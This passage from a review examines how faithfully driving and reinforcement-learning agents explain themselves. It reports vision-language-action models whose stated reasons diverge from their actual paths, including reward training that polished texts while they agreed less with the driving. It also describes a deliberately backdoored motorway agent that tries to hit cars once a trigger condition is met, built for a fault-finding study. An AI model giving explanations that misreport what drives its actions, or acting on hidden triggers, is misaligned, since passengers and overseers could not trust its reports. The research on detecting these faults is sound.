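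NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to improve the match. The model produced several texts and paths for each scene, and training made the ones with above-average reward more likely. The reward had three parts:

- **Reasoning.** A large language model compared the text with the reference explanation and graded it from 0 to 5.
- **Consistency.** A program converted the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and compared them with the intention stated in the text. The model earned 1 point if both the steering and the speed matched, and otherwise nothing.
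- **Path quality.** The model lost points for straying from the human driver's path, for collisions and for jerky motion.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a small version of the model:

| Training | Reasoning grade (0 to 5) | Consistency (0 to 1) | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| With reasoning reward | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
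| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good explanations improved the texts but made them agree less with the driving. Anyone who judged the model by its texts would have thought it had become easier to understand. The consistency reward corrected the drop in agreement, although some improvement was to be expected because training directly rewarded what the score measures.

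Learning to write reasons also seems to have improved the model's driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for a version that output only a path. The rates of close encounters, 3 and 4 per cent, were too similar to tell apart. NVIDIA also tested the model in a real car, which drove through city streets without human intervention.

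### Why agreement is not enough

Suppose the model writes that it is moving left because of a stopped lorry, and it does move left. The text may have caused the movement, or the sight of the lorry may have caused both separately. In the second case, the text and the movement could agree every time even though the text had no effect. Both are possible in Alpamayo-R1, because the part that generates the path receives the visual information as well as the text. The consistency reward doesn't distinguish between them, since a model can earn it either by making its path follow the text or by learning to write texts that describe the path it would have taken anyway.

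*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which an observer can assess from the model's outputs, from mechanistic faithfulness, which requires evidence that the action depends on the reasoning. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of driving models, recommends testing for this dependence by changing the reasoning and checking whether the path changes predictably.

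Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran tests of this kind. They kept the images the same, edited the model's text and measured how far the path moved. Even a harmless rewording can shift the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase:

$$\Delta_T = D(a_T, a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}}, a_{\text{self}})$$

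Here $D$ is the average distance between two paths, $a_{\text{self}}$ is the path that follows the model's own text, and $a_T$ is the path after edit $T$. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table shows the effects of the edits as a share of the camera effect, for three models on the same real driving scenes.

| Model | Path ends on the stated side | Effect of changing the stated decision | Effect of deleting the text |
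|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% | under 1% |

Of the models compared, AutoVLA's text agreed with its path most often, but changing the decision stated in the text changed its path the least. Deleting the text moved the path much further, so the presence of text seems to affect the path more than its content does. In this comparison, agreement was therefore a poor guide to which model acts on its stated reasons.

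The released version of Alpamayo-R1 used in this test was trained only by imitation, while its 2026 successor, Alpamayo-1.5, was also trained with reinforcement learning. The two are otherwise built alike, according to Manalu and colleagues. Contradicting the stated decision with a fixed template had an effect of 3 per cent on Alpamayo-R1 and 18 per cent on Alpamayo-1.5. Reinforcement learning may therefore have made the path depend more on the meaning of the text, but this comparison covers only two models.

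It did not make the stated direction more reliable, at least by this measure. The paths from both Alpamayo models ended on the stated side about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. But the measure may be unfair. NVIDIA's labels define a "nudge" as a brief movement to one side followed by a return to the original position, so the end of the path may not show which way the car went. A bend in the road could also put the end of the path on either side. A fairer test would compare the path with the lane throughout the manoeuvre.

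Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove an object given as a reason in the model's text. The new texts no longer mentioned the object, so they did respond to the scene. But the path didn't always match the new text. In one example, Alpamayo-1.5's original text described nudging right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the text described nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

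In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions about causes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37 per cent correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a matched general-purpose model and 46 per cent for guessing. Answers that the researchers' program couldn't read counted as wrong, so some of the gap may be due to formatting. Across the 13 models, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with error in the predicted path (r = −0.1), but with so few models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

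In one scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning with texts that called for contradictory manoeuvres, and its path did not change. This result is more extreme than the average effects Manalu and colleagues found, but a single scene can't show how common it is.

A model can respond weakly to edited text and still drive well. If the edited text reads "the road is clear" but the cameras show a pedestrian, the car should brake. A model that always followed its own text would be easier to explain and, in this case, more dangerous. But if the cameras can override the text, a passenger who reads that the car is about to stop can't be sure that it will.

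## Abstraction as a common vocabulary for explanations

The simulated driving systems describe the same road in different terms. One maps the vehicles, another divides responsibility for an action among seven inputs, and a third compares journey times. A reader who had all three would still have to work out how they fit together. Qing and colleagues note in their survey that existing methods are hard to combine directly because they differ so much in structure and apply to such different agents. They suggest abstracting the methods to a higher level before integrating them, but they devote only one sentence to the idea and give no procedure.

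One way to give explanations a common vocabulary is to make them all refer to the same simplified states, such as "slow lorry ahead, vehicle approaching on the left". Another is to put the explanation methods into a common form, so that one calculation explains several parts of the loop. Researchers have worked out the mathematics of both approaches, so it is possible to check what each would preserve.

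### Which states can share a description

A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that assigns each detailed state $s$ to a group $\phi(s)$. For example, a driving agent could group states that differ only in the colour of other cars. Researchers mostly use abstractions to speed up learning, since an agent needs less experience to learn about fewer states. How much detail an abstraction can safely ignore depends on what the groups have to preserve.

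Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier proposals into one scheme with five types of abstraction. The same researchers summarise it in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. From the strictest type to the loosest, two states may share a group only if they agree on:

- $\phi_{\text{model}}$: the reward for each action and the probability of moving to each group next
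- $\phi_{Q^\pi}$: the Q-values of every action under every policy
- $\phi_{Q^*}$: the Q-values of every action under the best policy
- $\phi_{a^*}$: the best action and its Q-value
- $\phi_{\pi^*}$: the best action only

For the strictest type, this means that for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

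Looser conditions let an abstraction group more states together. Walsh and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid world in which the state also includes a colour and a counter. The agent can change either one, but doing so only loses points, and the number lost by changing the colour depends on the colour. An abstraction that preserves the optimal Q-values has to keep the agent's position and the colour. One that preserves the best action and its value needs only the position, because the colour affects only how many points the agent would lose by taking an action it should never take. One that preserves only the best action needs just the horizontal position.

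An abstraction can be detailed enough to explain what the agent did but too coarse to explain what it rejected. For example, an observer who asks why the agent didn't change the colour needs to know what the agent would have lost by changing it.

The loosest type is also less reliable for planning. Under the other four, the best policy for the simplified problem is also best for the original one. The loosest type preserves only the best action, so it can group states of very different value, but a planner needs those values to decide which states to head for. In the grid world, planning with only the horizontal position gives a worse policy.

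The last three types in the list refer to the best possible policy. A trained agent may fall short of that policy, so an explanation of the agent would have to preserve its own actions and Q-values instead.

### Four situations behind the lorry

Suppose the car is behind the slow lorry in one of four equally common situations, which differ only in what is coming up on the left. Staying in lane is always worth 4 points. Pulling out earns 7 points at once, and if there is a collision, the agent receives the penalty on the next step. The manoeuvre then ends, and rewards are not discounted.

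| Approaching on the left | Chance of a collision | Penalty | Q-value of pulling out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 20% | 10 | 5 |
| Blue car | 20% | 10 | 5 |
| Motorcycle | 2% | 100 | 5 |
| Nothing | 0% | none | 7 |

Pulling out is best in all four situations, so an abstraction that preserves only the best action can merge them into "slow lorry ahead". A reader told that the car pulls out whenever there is a slow lorry ahead will always predict its action correctly. But if the explanation also gives the group's average chance of a collision, 10.5 per cent, and average Q-value, 5.5, both figures will be wrong for all four situations.

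Preserving the Q-values separates the empty lane from the rest but still groups the motorcycle with the two cars. The group's average chance of a collision is 14 per cent and its average penalty per collision is about 14.3, which gives an expected penalty of 2. The Q-value of 5 is therefore right for every situation in the group, but the chance and the penalty are wrong for all of them. When a motorcycle is approaching, a collision is one seventh as likely as the explanation indicates, and the penalty is seven times as large.

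The error matters when conditions change, for instance if rain again adds 5 percentage points to the risk. Someone with only the group's figures would expect a Q-value of about 4.3 and predict that the car still pulls out. That prediction is right for the two cars but wrong for the motorcycle, where the true Q-value falls to 0.

Only the strictest type of abstraction keeps the motorcycle separate, and it merges only the red and blue cars. An explanation meant to cover the policy, the rewards and the transition dynamics together therefore needs this type, which simplifies the least.

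On a real road, exact grouping might not simplify anything, since no two situations are identical. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, therefore study groups of states that are only nearly alike, and they prove limits on how much reward the agent can lose by using them. These limits don't cover errors in an explanation. For example, merging the motorcycle with the cars doesn't reduce the agent's reward in dry weather, but it misstates the risk.

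### Abstract policy graphs

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced the abstract policy graph, the best-known use of state abstraction for explaining a trained agent. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow gives the probability that this action leads from one group to another. A reader can follow the arrows to see what the agent will probably do over the next several steps, or look for loops in which it might get stuck.

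The method needs the policy, an estimate $V(s)$ of each state's value, and a sample of recorded transitions. It works as follows for features that are either present or absent:

1. Discard every transition in which the recorded action differs from what the current policy would do, then group the remaining states by action.
2. For each feature $f$ in each group, calculate its importance, $I_f = \left| \bar V_{f=0} - \bar V_{f=1} \right| \sqrt{p_{f=0}\, p_{f=1}}$. Here $\bar V$ is the average value of the states without or with the feature, and $p$ is their share of the group.
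3. Find the group with the most important feature and split it on that feature. Repeat until no feature's importance exceeds a chosen threshold.
4. Count how often the recorded transitions lead from each group to every other group.

In the lorry example, all four situations start in one group because the car always pulls out. Their values are 5, 5, 5 and 7. The importance of "vehicle approaching" is $2 \times \sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25}$, or about 0.87, while "motorcycle" and "red" each score about 0.29. The method therefore splits off the empty lane first. The other three situations all have a value of 5, so every feature's importance drops to zero and the splitting stops, however low the threshold. The finished graph shows the same 14 per cent chance of a collision for cars and motorcycles.

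This happens because the method groups states by the agent's action and by value, much like $\phi_{a^*}$. Topin and Veloso chose value because it is usually available for a trained agent, and because states with similar values probably lead to similar rewards. But the method accepts other measures. If an engineer used the chance of a collision instead, the method would separate the motorcycle.

The graph also assumes that the next group depends only on the present one. In the example, the next group depends partly on whether the approaching vehicle is a motorcycle, which the present group doesn't record. Topin and Veloso acknowledge that the assumption introduces errors but report that it works well in practice.

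An abstract policy graph is a multi-part explanation because it shows both what the agent does and how the environment tends to respond, but it does not show the rewards. The method also discards transitions with any action other than the one the agent would take, so the graph can't show what would have happened if the car had stayed behind the lorry.

The graphs can stay fairly small. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes Topin and Veloso's evaluation as computational and reports that the explanation grew linearly while the number of states grew exponentially. The running time is at worst proportional to the number of transitions and to the square of the number of features. Saulières lists nine works that fit some kind of graph to a finished policy.

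### One rule for actions, outcomes and predictions

The other way to follow Qing and colleagues' suggestion is to use one method for several parts of the loop. Liessner and colleagues divided a speed controller's action among its inputs with SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value from game theory. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) investigated what else the Shapley value could divide.

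The Shapley value shares out the result of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are the features of a state, $F$ is the full set of features, and $v(C)$ is the result when only the features in the set $C$ are known. The share of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

This is the same average over every order of revealing the features as in SHAP. (The letter $\phi$ is standard both for this share and for a state abstraction, but the two are unrelated.)

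The Shapley value is the only rule for dividing a result among features that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the difference between the result when all features are known and the result when none are. Features that always make the same difference get equal shares. A feature that never makes a difference gets nothing. If two results are added together, each feature's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two results.

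*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 members each and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, so each party has one third of the power.

The 2025 paper applies the rule to three quantities, each with its own definition of $v(C)$:

- For behaviour, $v(C)$ is the probability that the agent takes a given action. If some features are unknown, it is the average probability over the states that match the known ones, weighted by how often the agent visits them.
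- For outcomes, it is the total reward the agent would actually collect if it had to act on the known features in this state and could see everything elsewhere.
- For predictions, it is an estimate of the agent's total reward by someone who knows only those features. The agent itself still sees everything.

In the paper's main example, a car follows two road signs to its destination. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for arriving, so it collects 8 points from the first junction onward and 9 from the second onward. Turning left at the first junction would lead to the destination by an equally short route, but turning right at the second would take the car off the map and end the drive with −1.

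The car always meets one sign of each kind, so without any features it has a 50 per cent chance of turning either way. The return at the second junction would then be $0.5 \times 9 + 0.5 \times (-1) = 4$. The predicted return without any features is the average of 8 and 9.

| Quantity | Nothing known | Direction only | Distance only | Both | Share of direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: chance of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
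| First junction: actual return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First junction: predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: chance of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second junction: actual return | 4 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Second junction: predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0.25 |

For example, the share of direction in the actual return at the second junction is $\tfrac{1}{2}[(9-4)+(9-9)] = 2.5$.

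At the first junction, the sign's direction affects which way the car turns but not its actual return, since both routes are equally good. The sign's direction lowers the predicted return, because a sign pointing right means the car still has two turns to make. A passenger who saw only the sign's share for behaviour might conclude that the car would do badly without it.

### Why the three must be kept apart

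Confusing these quantities has led to mistakes. According to the 2023 paper, earlier researchers had applied SHAP to value functions without working out what the results meant. Beechey and colleagues show that these results explain a prediction but don't identify the features that help the agent perform well.

In noughts and crosses, for example, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is zero in every state and every square gets a share of zero. But when the opponent has two in a row, the agent has to block. If it couldn't see those two squares, it might miss the block and lose, so they get the largest shares for the actual return.

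A feature can also help the agent while lowering the predicted return. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the hidden code has two letters, each A or B. The agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue has a large positive share for the next guess and for the actual return, because it narrows the code to AB or BA. But its share for the predicted return is strongly negative, because a clue of zero would have left only BB.

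The common form works less well for global explanations. Beechey and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that, for behaviour and for predictions, a feature's average share over all the states the agent visits is always exactly zero, so this average can't show which features matter in general. Each share measures a departure from the agent's average, and the departures cancel out. In the road-sign example, the direction's shares of the predicted return are −0.25 and 0.25.

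The average for outcomes does not have to be zero. The 2023 paper also defines a global version that hides a feature in every state at once. In one small grid, the horizontal coordinate contributes 1.43 points to the agent's performance and the vertical coordinate contributes 0.64.

### The cost of the calculation

An exact explanation requires $v(C)$ for every subset of the features, and each value can involve an average over all states. The amount of computation therefore grows as $2^{|F|} \times |S|$. Septon and colleagues' motorway agents receive 25 numbers, which have about 34 million subsets. The largest exact example in the 2025 paper is a game of Minesweeper with 16 squares and about 175,000 states, and even there the researchers had to estimate the returns from simulated play.

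*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains neural networks to estimate the shares. To explain behaviour, one network takes a state with randomly chosen features hidden and predicts how likely the agent is to take each action. Many states look the same with those features hidden, so the network's best prediction is the average of the agent's action probabilities across them, which is the required $v(C)$. A second network learns to output the shares of all features at once. Explaining outcomes requires another network, which learns to predict the agent's return if it had to act on limited information in one particular state.

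In a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, where exact answers are available, the networks for outcome explanations reached a mean squared error below 0.01, so their typical error could still be up to 0.1, or 10 percentage points for a probability. Errors in the first network also carried over into the later ones.

The method remained practical in much larger versions of the game. The second network needed between 0.7 and 0.8 million training updates whether the game had 24 features or 36, and the version with 36 has at least 280 billion states. Nobody can calculate the exact shares at that size, so the low final error shows only that the second network matches the first, which may itself be wrong.

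Beechey and Şimşek replaced the first network with one random matching state, drawn at each update. In the small game, this halved the total training time and gave more accurate shares. They also trained the explanation networks alongside an agent that was still learning. The explanations became inaccurate when the agent improved suddenly, unless the explanation networks made at least 10 updates for each of the agent's.

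They leave continuous states, such as exact speeds and distances, for future work. Matching states are hard to sample there because almost no recorded state has exactly the same speed as the present one. Camera images also have too many features for a passenger to learn much from a share for each pixel. The 2023 paper mentions giving shares to groups of features instead, but this would bring back the question of which details a group can safely ignore.

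### Signs that do not exist

The shares also depend on what it means for a feature to be unknown. In the road-sign table, distance gets the same shares as direction, although the car follows the arrows. On this route, a distance of 10 miles always comes with an arrow to the right, so either feature identifies the sign. A feature gets credit for the information it carries, whether or not the agent uses it.

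SHAP usually fills in unknown features independently of the known ones. To hide the direction on the first sign, it would keep the 10 miles and pick a left or right arrow with equal probability. A car that only follows arrows would then turn right half the time, the same as when no features are known. Direction now gets a share of 0.5 and distance gets zero, which is consistent with the car ignoring distance.

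But the calculation includes a sign that points left at 10 miles, which the car never encounters. A simple rule about arrows still gives a sensible answer for that sign, but a neural network might output anything, because it was never trained on one like it. On a motorway, filling in features independently could put two vehicles in the same place. The same problem led Atrey and colleagues to test saliency maps by changing the game rather than the picture.

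Beechey and colleagues prefer to average over real states because they consider answers about impossible ones uninterpretable. They also argue that a neural network usually uses every feature to some extent, so few features should get a share of zero. Averaging over only real states and including impossible ones are both defensible, but they give different explanations of the same turn, so a reader needs to know which method produced the numbers.

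### What a shared unit leaves out

The Shapley framework comes close to a common vocabulary because it uses the same features to explain an action, its result and a prediction. One of its four conditions could also connect it to reward decomposition. If the predicted return is the sum of progress, lane and collision values, each feature's share of the return is the sum of its shares of those three values. A table of features against reward types could then show that the approaching car contributes to the predicted return through the collision value and the lorry through the progress value. The linked reward bars and saliency maps in Anderson and colleagues' tank game were a step in this direction.

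Readers of such a table would still have to supply the reasons themselves. The 2025 paper warns that Shapley values don't reveal causal mechanisms and that people easily read too much into them. One of its examples comes from the researchers' own 2023 paper, in which they accidentally swapped the shares of a taxi's two coordinates and gave a plausible reason why the wrong coordinate mattered more. They attribute the misreading to looking at only some of the feature combinations that make up each share.

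The researchers recommend treating any interpretation of the shares as a hypothesis and testing it. In Minesweeper, unopened squares with mines had negative shares of the actual return, perhaps because seeing them as unopened made the agent more likely to open them. A separate calculation for the agent's behaviour supported this explanation. The researchers call for user studies of the framework because they have so far judged its explanations by their own understanding of the games.

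The shares also leave out how the environment produces a result. At the second junction, the direction on the sign is worth 2.5 points because a wrong turn lowers the return from 9 to −1. In the example, the wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the drive. If it instead added ten turns to the trip before the car arrived, the return would also be −1, and every number in the table would stay the same. A passenger would need to find out where the other road goes to know whether a missed sign means arriving late or not at all.

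## Prototypes that join explanations through causes or conversation

Several prototypes try to explain how the environment turns an action into a result, which Shapley values don't show. Some connect the parts of the loop in a chain of causes, and others let the user ask about one part at a time.

### Doing A now because it makes B possible

People often explain an action by what it makes possible later. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 30 people watched agents play the strategy game StarCraft II and explained the agents' behaviour in their own words. Across the 240 explanations, references to future actions were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and features of the game. Psychologists call this pattern an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, moving left enables the car to accelerate past the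 lorry, and passing it brings the progress reward.

The researchers call B the distal action. Their prototype has three components:

- **A causal graph.** Its nodes are quantities such as the number of barracks and the number of allied units. Each arrow stands for an action through which one quantity affects another, and every path ends in a reward, such as enemy units destroyed.
- **A decision tree that imitates the agent.** The researchers train it on recorded states and actions. They allow it only as many end points as there are actions, so that it stays readable.
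- **A predictor of later actions.** This is a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence of recent states and actions and outputs the distal action.

Suppose the agent trains a marine, and a user asks why it didn't build a barracks. The program uses the tree to find how the state would have to differ for the tree to choose a barracks. It keeps only the differences that lie on the graph's path from building a barracks to the rewards. Then it adds the goal at the end of the path and the predicted later action. The resulting explanation is that the agent has fewer allied units than the optimal number, 18, so it trains a marine to make an attack possible, and its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

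That sentence covers the state, the policy, the goal and some of the transition dynamics. But the graph contains what the researchers think matters in the game, which may not be what the agent uses. Atrey and colleagues found that changing the displayed score in Amidar made the agent play worse. A person drawing a causal graph of Amidar would probably not connect the displayed score to the player's route, so the program would delete the score from the explanation. The explanation would then look sensible even when the agent was behaving oddly.

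The tree can also mispredict the agent's next action. Across six tasks, its accuracy ranged from 68 per cent (a simulated two-legged walker) to 97 per cent (StarCraft II). It was more accurate in every task than an earlier method that predicted actions from the causal graph.

To test the explanations, the researchers recruited 90 people through Mechanical Turk. Each person worked through three StarCraft II scenarios, one with no explanations, one with causal explanations only, and one with distal explanations. They watched four clips and could ask why the agent did or didn't take an action. They then watched four new clips and predicted what would come next. Each combination of scenario and explanation had 30 people.

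| Scenario | No explanation | Causal only | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 50% or 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

Distal explanations led to significantly more correct answers than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly more than causal explanations only in the building task (p < 0.001). The building task was also the only one where distal explanations got significantly more top ratings than causal ones on all four satisfaction measures.

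The building task also differed in that people had to choose their own next action to help the agent, instead of predicting the agent's. An explanation that states what the current action makes possible may come close to revealing the building order, and the researchers did not test whether a plain list of building steps would have worked as well.

They drew all the causal graphs by hand, which they acknowledge may be infeasible in larger domains. *CausalXRL* instead learns its graphs from the agent's recorded experience, and it predicted behaviour accurately on four benchmarks. But that experience reflects the agent's habits and training conditions. Recordings of the original CoinRun levels, for example, could hardly show whether the agent was heading for the coin or for the end of the level.

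### Goals, dispositions and expectations

Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, propose a wider causal chain. They adapted it from a psychological model of how people explain each other's behaviour. It has seven elements, illustrated here with the lorry:

- Perception: the lorry is slow and a car is approaching on the left.
- Expectation: other drivers expect the car to keep to the proper lane.
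- Disposition: rain has taken the car past a safety threshold, so avoiding a collision temporarily has priority.
- Goal: get past the lorry.
- Action: change lane.
- Event: something the car doesn't control, such as a wheel slipping.
- Outcome: the car passes the lorry, or doesn't.

An explanation needn't include the whole chain. Someone who asks about a scratched hand may be satisfied with "I tripped", because they can fill in the rest.

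Dazeley and colleagues, who did not build a system themselves, found that most existing work fitted a simplified version of their framework with only perception, action and outcome. Nobody seemed to have based explanations on the agent's currently selected goal. Others have since made progress on goals. Rietz and colleagues displayed the agent's current destination next to its reward bars, and the cooking agent tested by Fernandes and Sardinha announced its current subtask. Distal explanations also mention a goal, but the program takes it from the hand-drawn graph.

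None of the prototypes described here reports a disposition or a social expectation, because an ordinary agent has one fixed reward and no changing priorities to report. Dazeley and colleagues consider it fairly meaningless to explain the choice of a goal when there is only one. Engineers would first have to build an agent that switches between objectives, for example from speed to safety. Without that, calling a self-driving car "cautious" describes only how its driving looks to an observer.

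### Which reward sources are nearby

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start from the problem that a Q-value combines everything the agent learned into one number. While the agent trains, they train an additional network, called an influence predictor, for each source of reward $c$. It learns from the agent's experience with the update

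$$U_c(s_t,a_t) = |r^{c}_{t+1}| + \gamma \max_{a'} U_c(s_{t+1},a')$$

The absolute value turns penalties into positive numbers, so $U_c$ measures how strongly a reward source affects a state, whether the effect is good or bad. When a user asks why the agent didn't take another route, the program simulates both routes and compares the average influence of each source along them. A template turns the largest differences into a sentence, for example that going down passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles, while going up "feels safer".

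As in the Hybrid Reward Architecture, each predictor learns its values as if the agent will head for that predictor's reward source from the next step on. The grid test used a discount factor of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, so the predictor for danger should learn a value of 1 for stepping onto a dangerous object, 0.5 for a move that leaves the agent one step away, and 0.25 for a move that leaves it two steps away. These values are the same even for an agent that would never touch the object, so they show how close the danger is rather than how likely the agent is to run into it.

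In the grid test, 81 people predicted which of two routes an agent would take past coloured objects, one kind of which was dangerous. The researchers chose the dangerous kind after each person's first prediction, so that this prediction was always wrong. They then counted how many people got both of the next two right:

| Explanation | Both predictions right |
|---|---|
| Experiential | 86% |
| Average Q-values of the two routes | 67% |
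| Heatmap of the agent's values | 63% |
| None | 55% |

Only the difference between experiential explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. With about 20 people in each group, the lead of experiential explanations over the other two types could be due to chance.

The explanations also differed in content. For this task, people needed to know which objects were dangerous, and the experiential explanation identified them, while the Q-values and the heatmap didn't. A sentence such as "blue objects are dangerous" might have helped just as much without any influence predictors.

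Alabdulkarim and colleagues also checked how well the predictors match the agent. Combining the predictors reproduced the agent's action 72 per cent of the time, or 76 per cent with a trained classifier. Agreement was higher in states where at least one influence was strong. In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, they trained 15 predictors, whose combined values differed from the agent's own by about 3 per cent over nine runs. This comparison covers only states the agent visited, and they report no results from human participants for Crafter.

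### Asking for a clip

Other prototypes leave the choice of explanation to the user. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a search tool for recordings of a simulated motorway agent. From drop-down menus, the user chooses how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The program translates the choices into a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. A user who wants to see how the agent gets out from behind slow vehicles could ask for

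$$\text{behind} \;\wedge\; F\,\neg\text{behind} \;\wedge\; FG\,\text{left lane}$$

Here $F$ means "eventually" and $G$ means "always". The clip must start with the car behind a vehicle, include a point where the car is no longer behind one, and end with the car in the left lane. The motorway menus allow 30,000 different queries.

In the first study, 40 people without training in logic matched queries to clips and descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90 per cent chose the right answer from four options. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misunderstanding the conditions on the middle of a clip.

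The second study tested whether the tool helps people find a fault. The researchers built an agent that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then started trying to hit other cars. Thirteen graduate students looked for the trigger, eight using queries and five watching clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

| | Queries | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before exploring (0 to 3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
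| Average score afterwards (0 to 3) | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Found the exact trigger | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |

Students with queries could test a hypothesis by asking for clips that might disprove it. Three of the five students with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, who had no way to do this, replaced the correct answer with a vaguer one. The groups were far too small to establish a difference, and one of the researchers interviewed every student during the task.

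A query can refer only to features an expert has defined in advance, so a user can't ask about motorcycles if the menus list only vehicles. This is again the problem of choosing a state abstraction. If a search finds nothing, either the agent never behaves that way or the recordings don't include the situation.

### Asking a language model

A language model lets people ask questions about an agent in their own words. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version, which learns a compact model of an agent's behaviour and uses a language model to explain it. Users could ask for clarification or ask about alternatives, and the explanations were as helpful as a human expert's. The method uses only observed states and actions, so it has no direct access to the rewards the agent expects.

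*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) connects a language model to several explanation tools. One uses SHAP to show which inputs influenced an action. Another simulates the future and splits the expected reward by type and by time, so an engineer can see which reward the agent pursues first. The others simulate alternatives. The agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks and must keep the two lower tanks at target levels.

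One user question was what would happen if a simple on-off controller replaced the agent between 4,000 and 4,200 seconds, with each pump switching between a high and a low voltage. Five language-model components handle such a question:

1. The coordinator matches the question to the tool that simulates a different policy, and extracts the time period.
2. The coder writes the on-off rule as a short program.
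3. The system runs the program in the simulator. If it crashes, the debugger turns the error message into advice and the coder tries again, up to a fixed limit.
4. The evaluator compares the simulated pump voltages with the user's request. If they don't match, the program goes back through the debugger.
5. The explainer receives the plots and describes them. In this case, the level in the first tank dropped sharply below its target, the second tank overshot, and the rewards were lower than under the agent.

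Kim and colleagues tested the first step on 90 questions. With a few examples in its instructions, GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5 per cent of the time, while the smallest model tested was right 88.7 per cent of the time. Newer models would probably do better than either. For the coding steps, they ran ten questions seven times each and allowed up to ten attempts. The debugger greatly reduced failures, and without it the coder often repeated the same kind of error.

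They didn't measure an error rate for the last step, which produces the text people read. They judged a few examples themselves and had no users try the system. The closest comparison is the test of the driving system AXIS, which used a language model as a judge. AXIS's explanations helped the judge more reliably with the car's goals than with its next action.

### Modelling the person who asks

A system could also choose an explanation by predicting how the observer will interpret it. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, give the agent a model of an observer who reasons as the agent does but doesn't know which policy it is following. To explain an action in state $s$, the agent highlights the part of the image, $m$, that makes its true policy $\pi_R$ most probable to this imagined observer:

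$$\hat m = \arg\max_m \log P^{H}_{R}(\pi_R \mid s, m)$$

Suppose the observer thinks the car is equally likely to be seeking speed or the left lane. The car is four times as likely to highlight the lorry if it seeks speed as if it seeks the left lane, but equally likely to highlight the lane markings either way. If the car does seek speed, it therefore highlights the lorry, which raises the observer's probability for that policy from 50 to 80 per cent. Highlighting the markings would leave it at 50.

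The results for explanations are preliminary. In a grid of coloured cells, the agent mostly highlighted obstacles and the colour that earned it rewards. Persiani and Hellström give a few examples of this highlighting but no measurements or user study of it. The paper's only user study was on a different task, in which people guessed a robot's goal faster when the robot announced its most informative actions first.

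The method also leaves out other colours because they would suggest the wrong policy. If one of those colours influenced the agent, omitting it would make the picture clearer but less faithful. Real observers also may not reason like the agent, as the Pac-Man goal study suggested.

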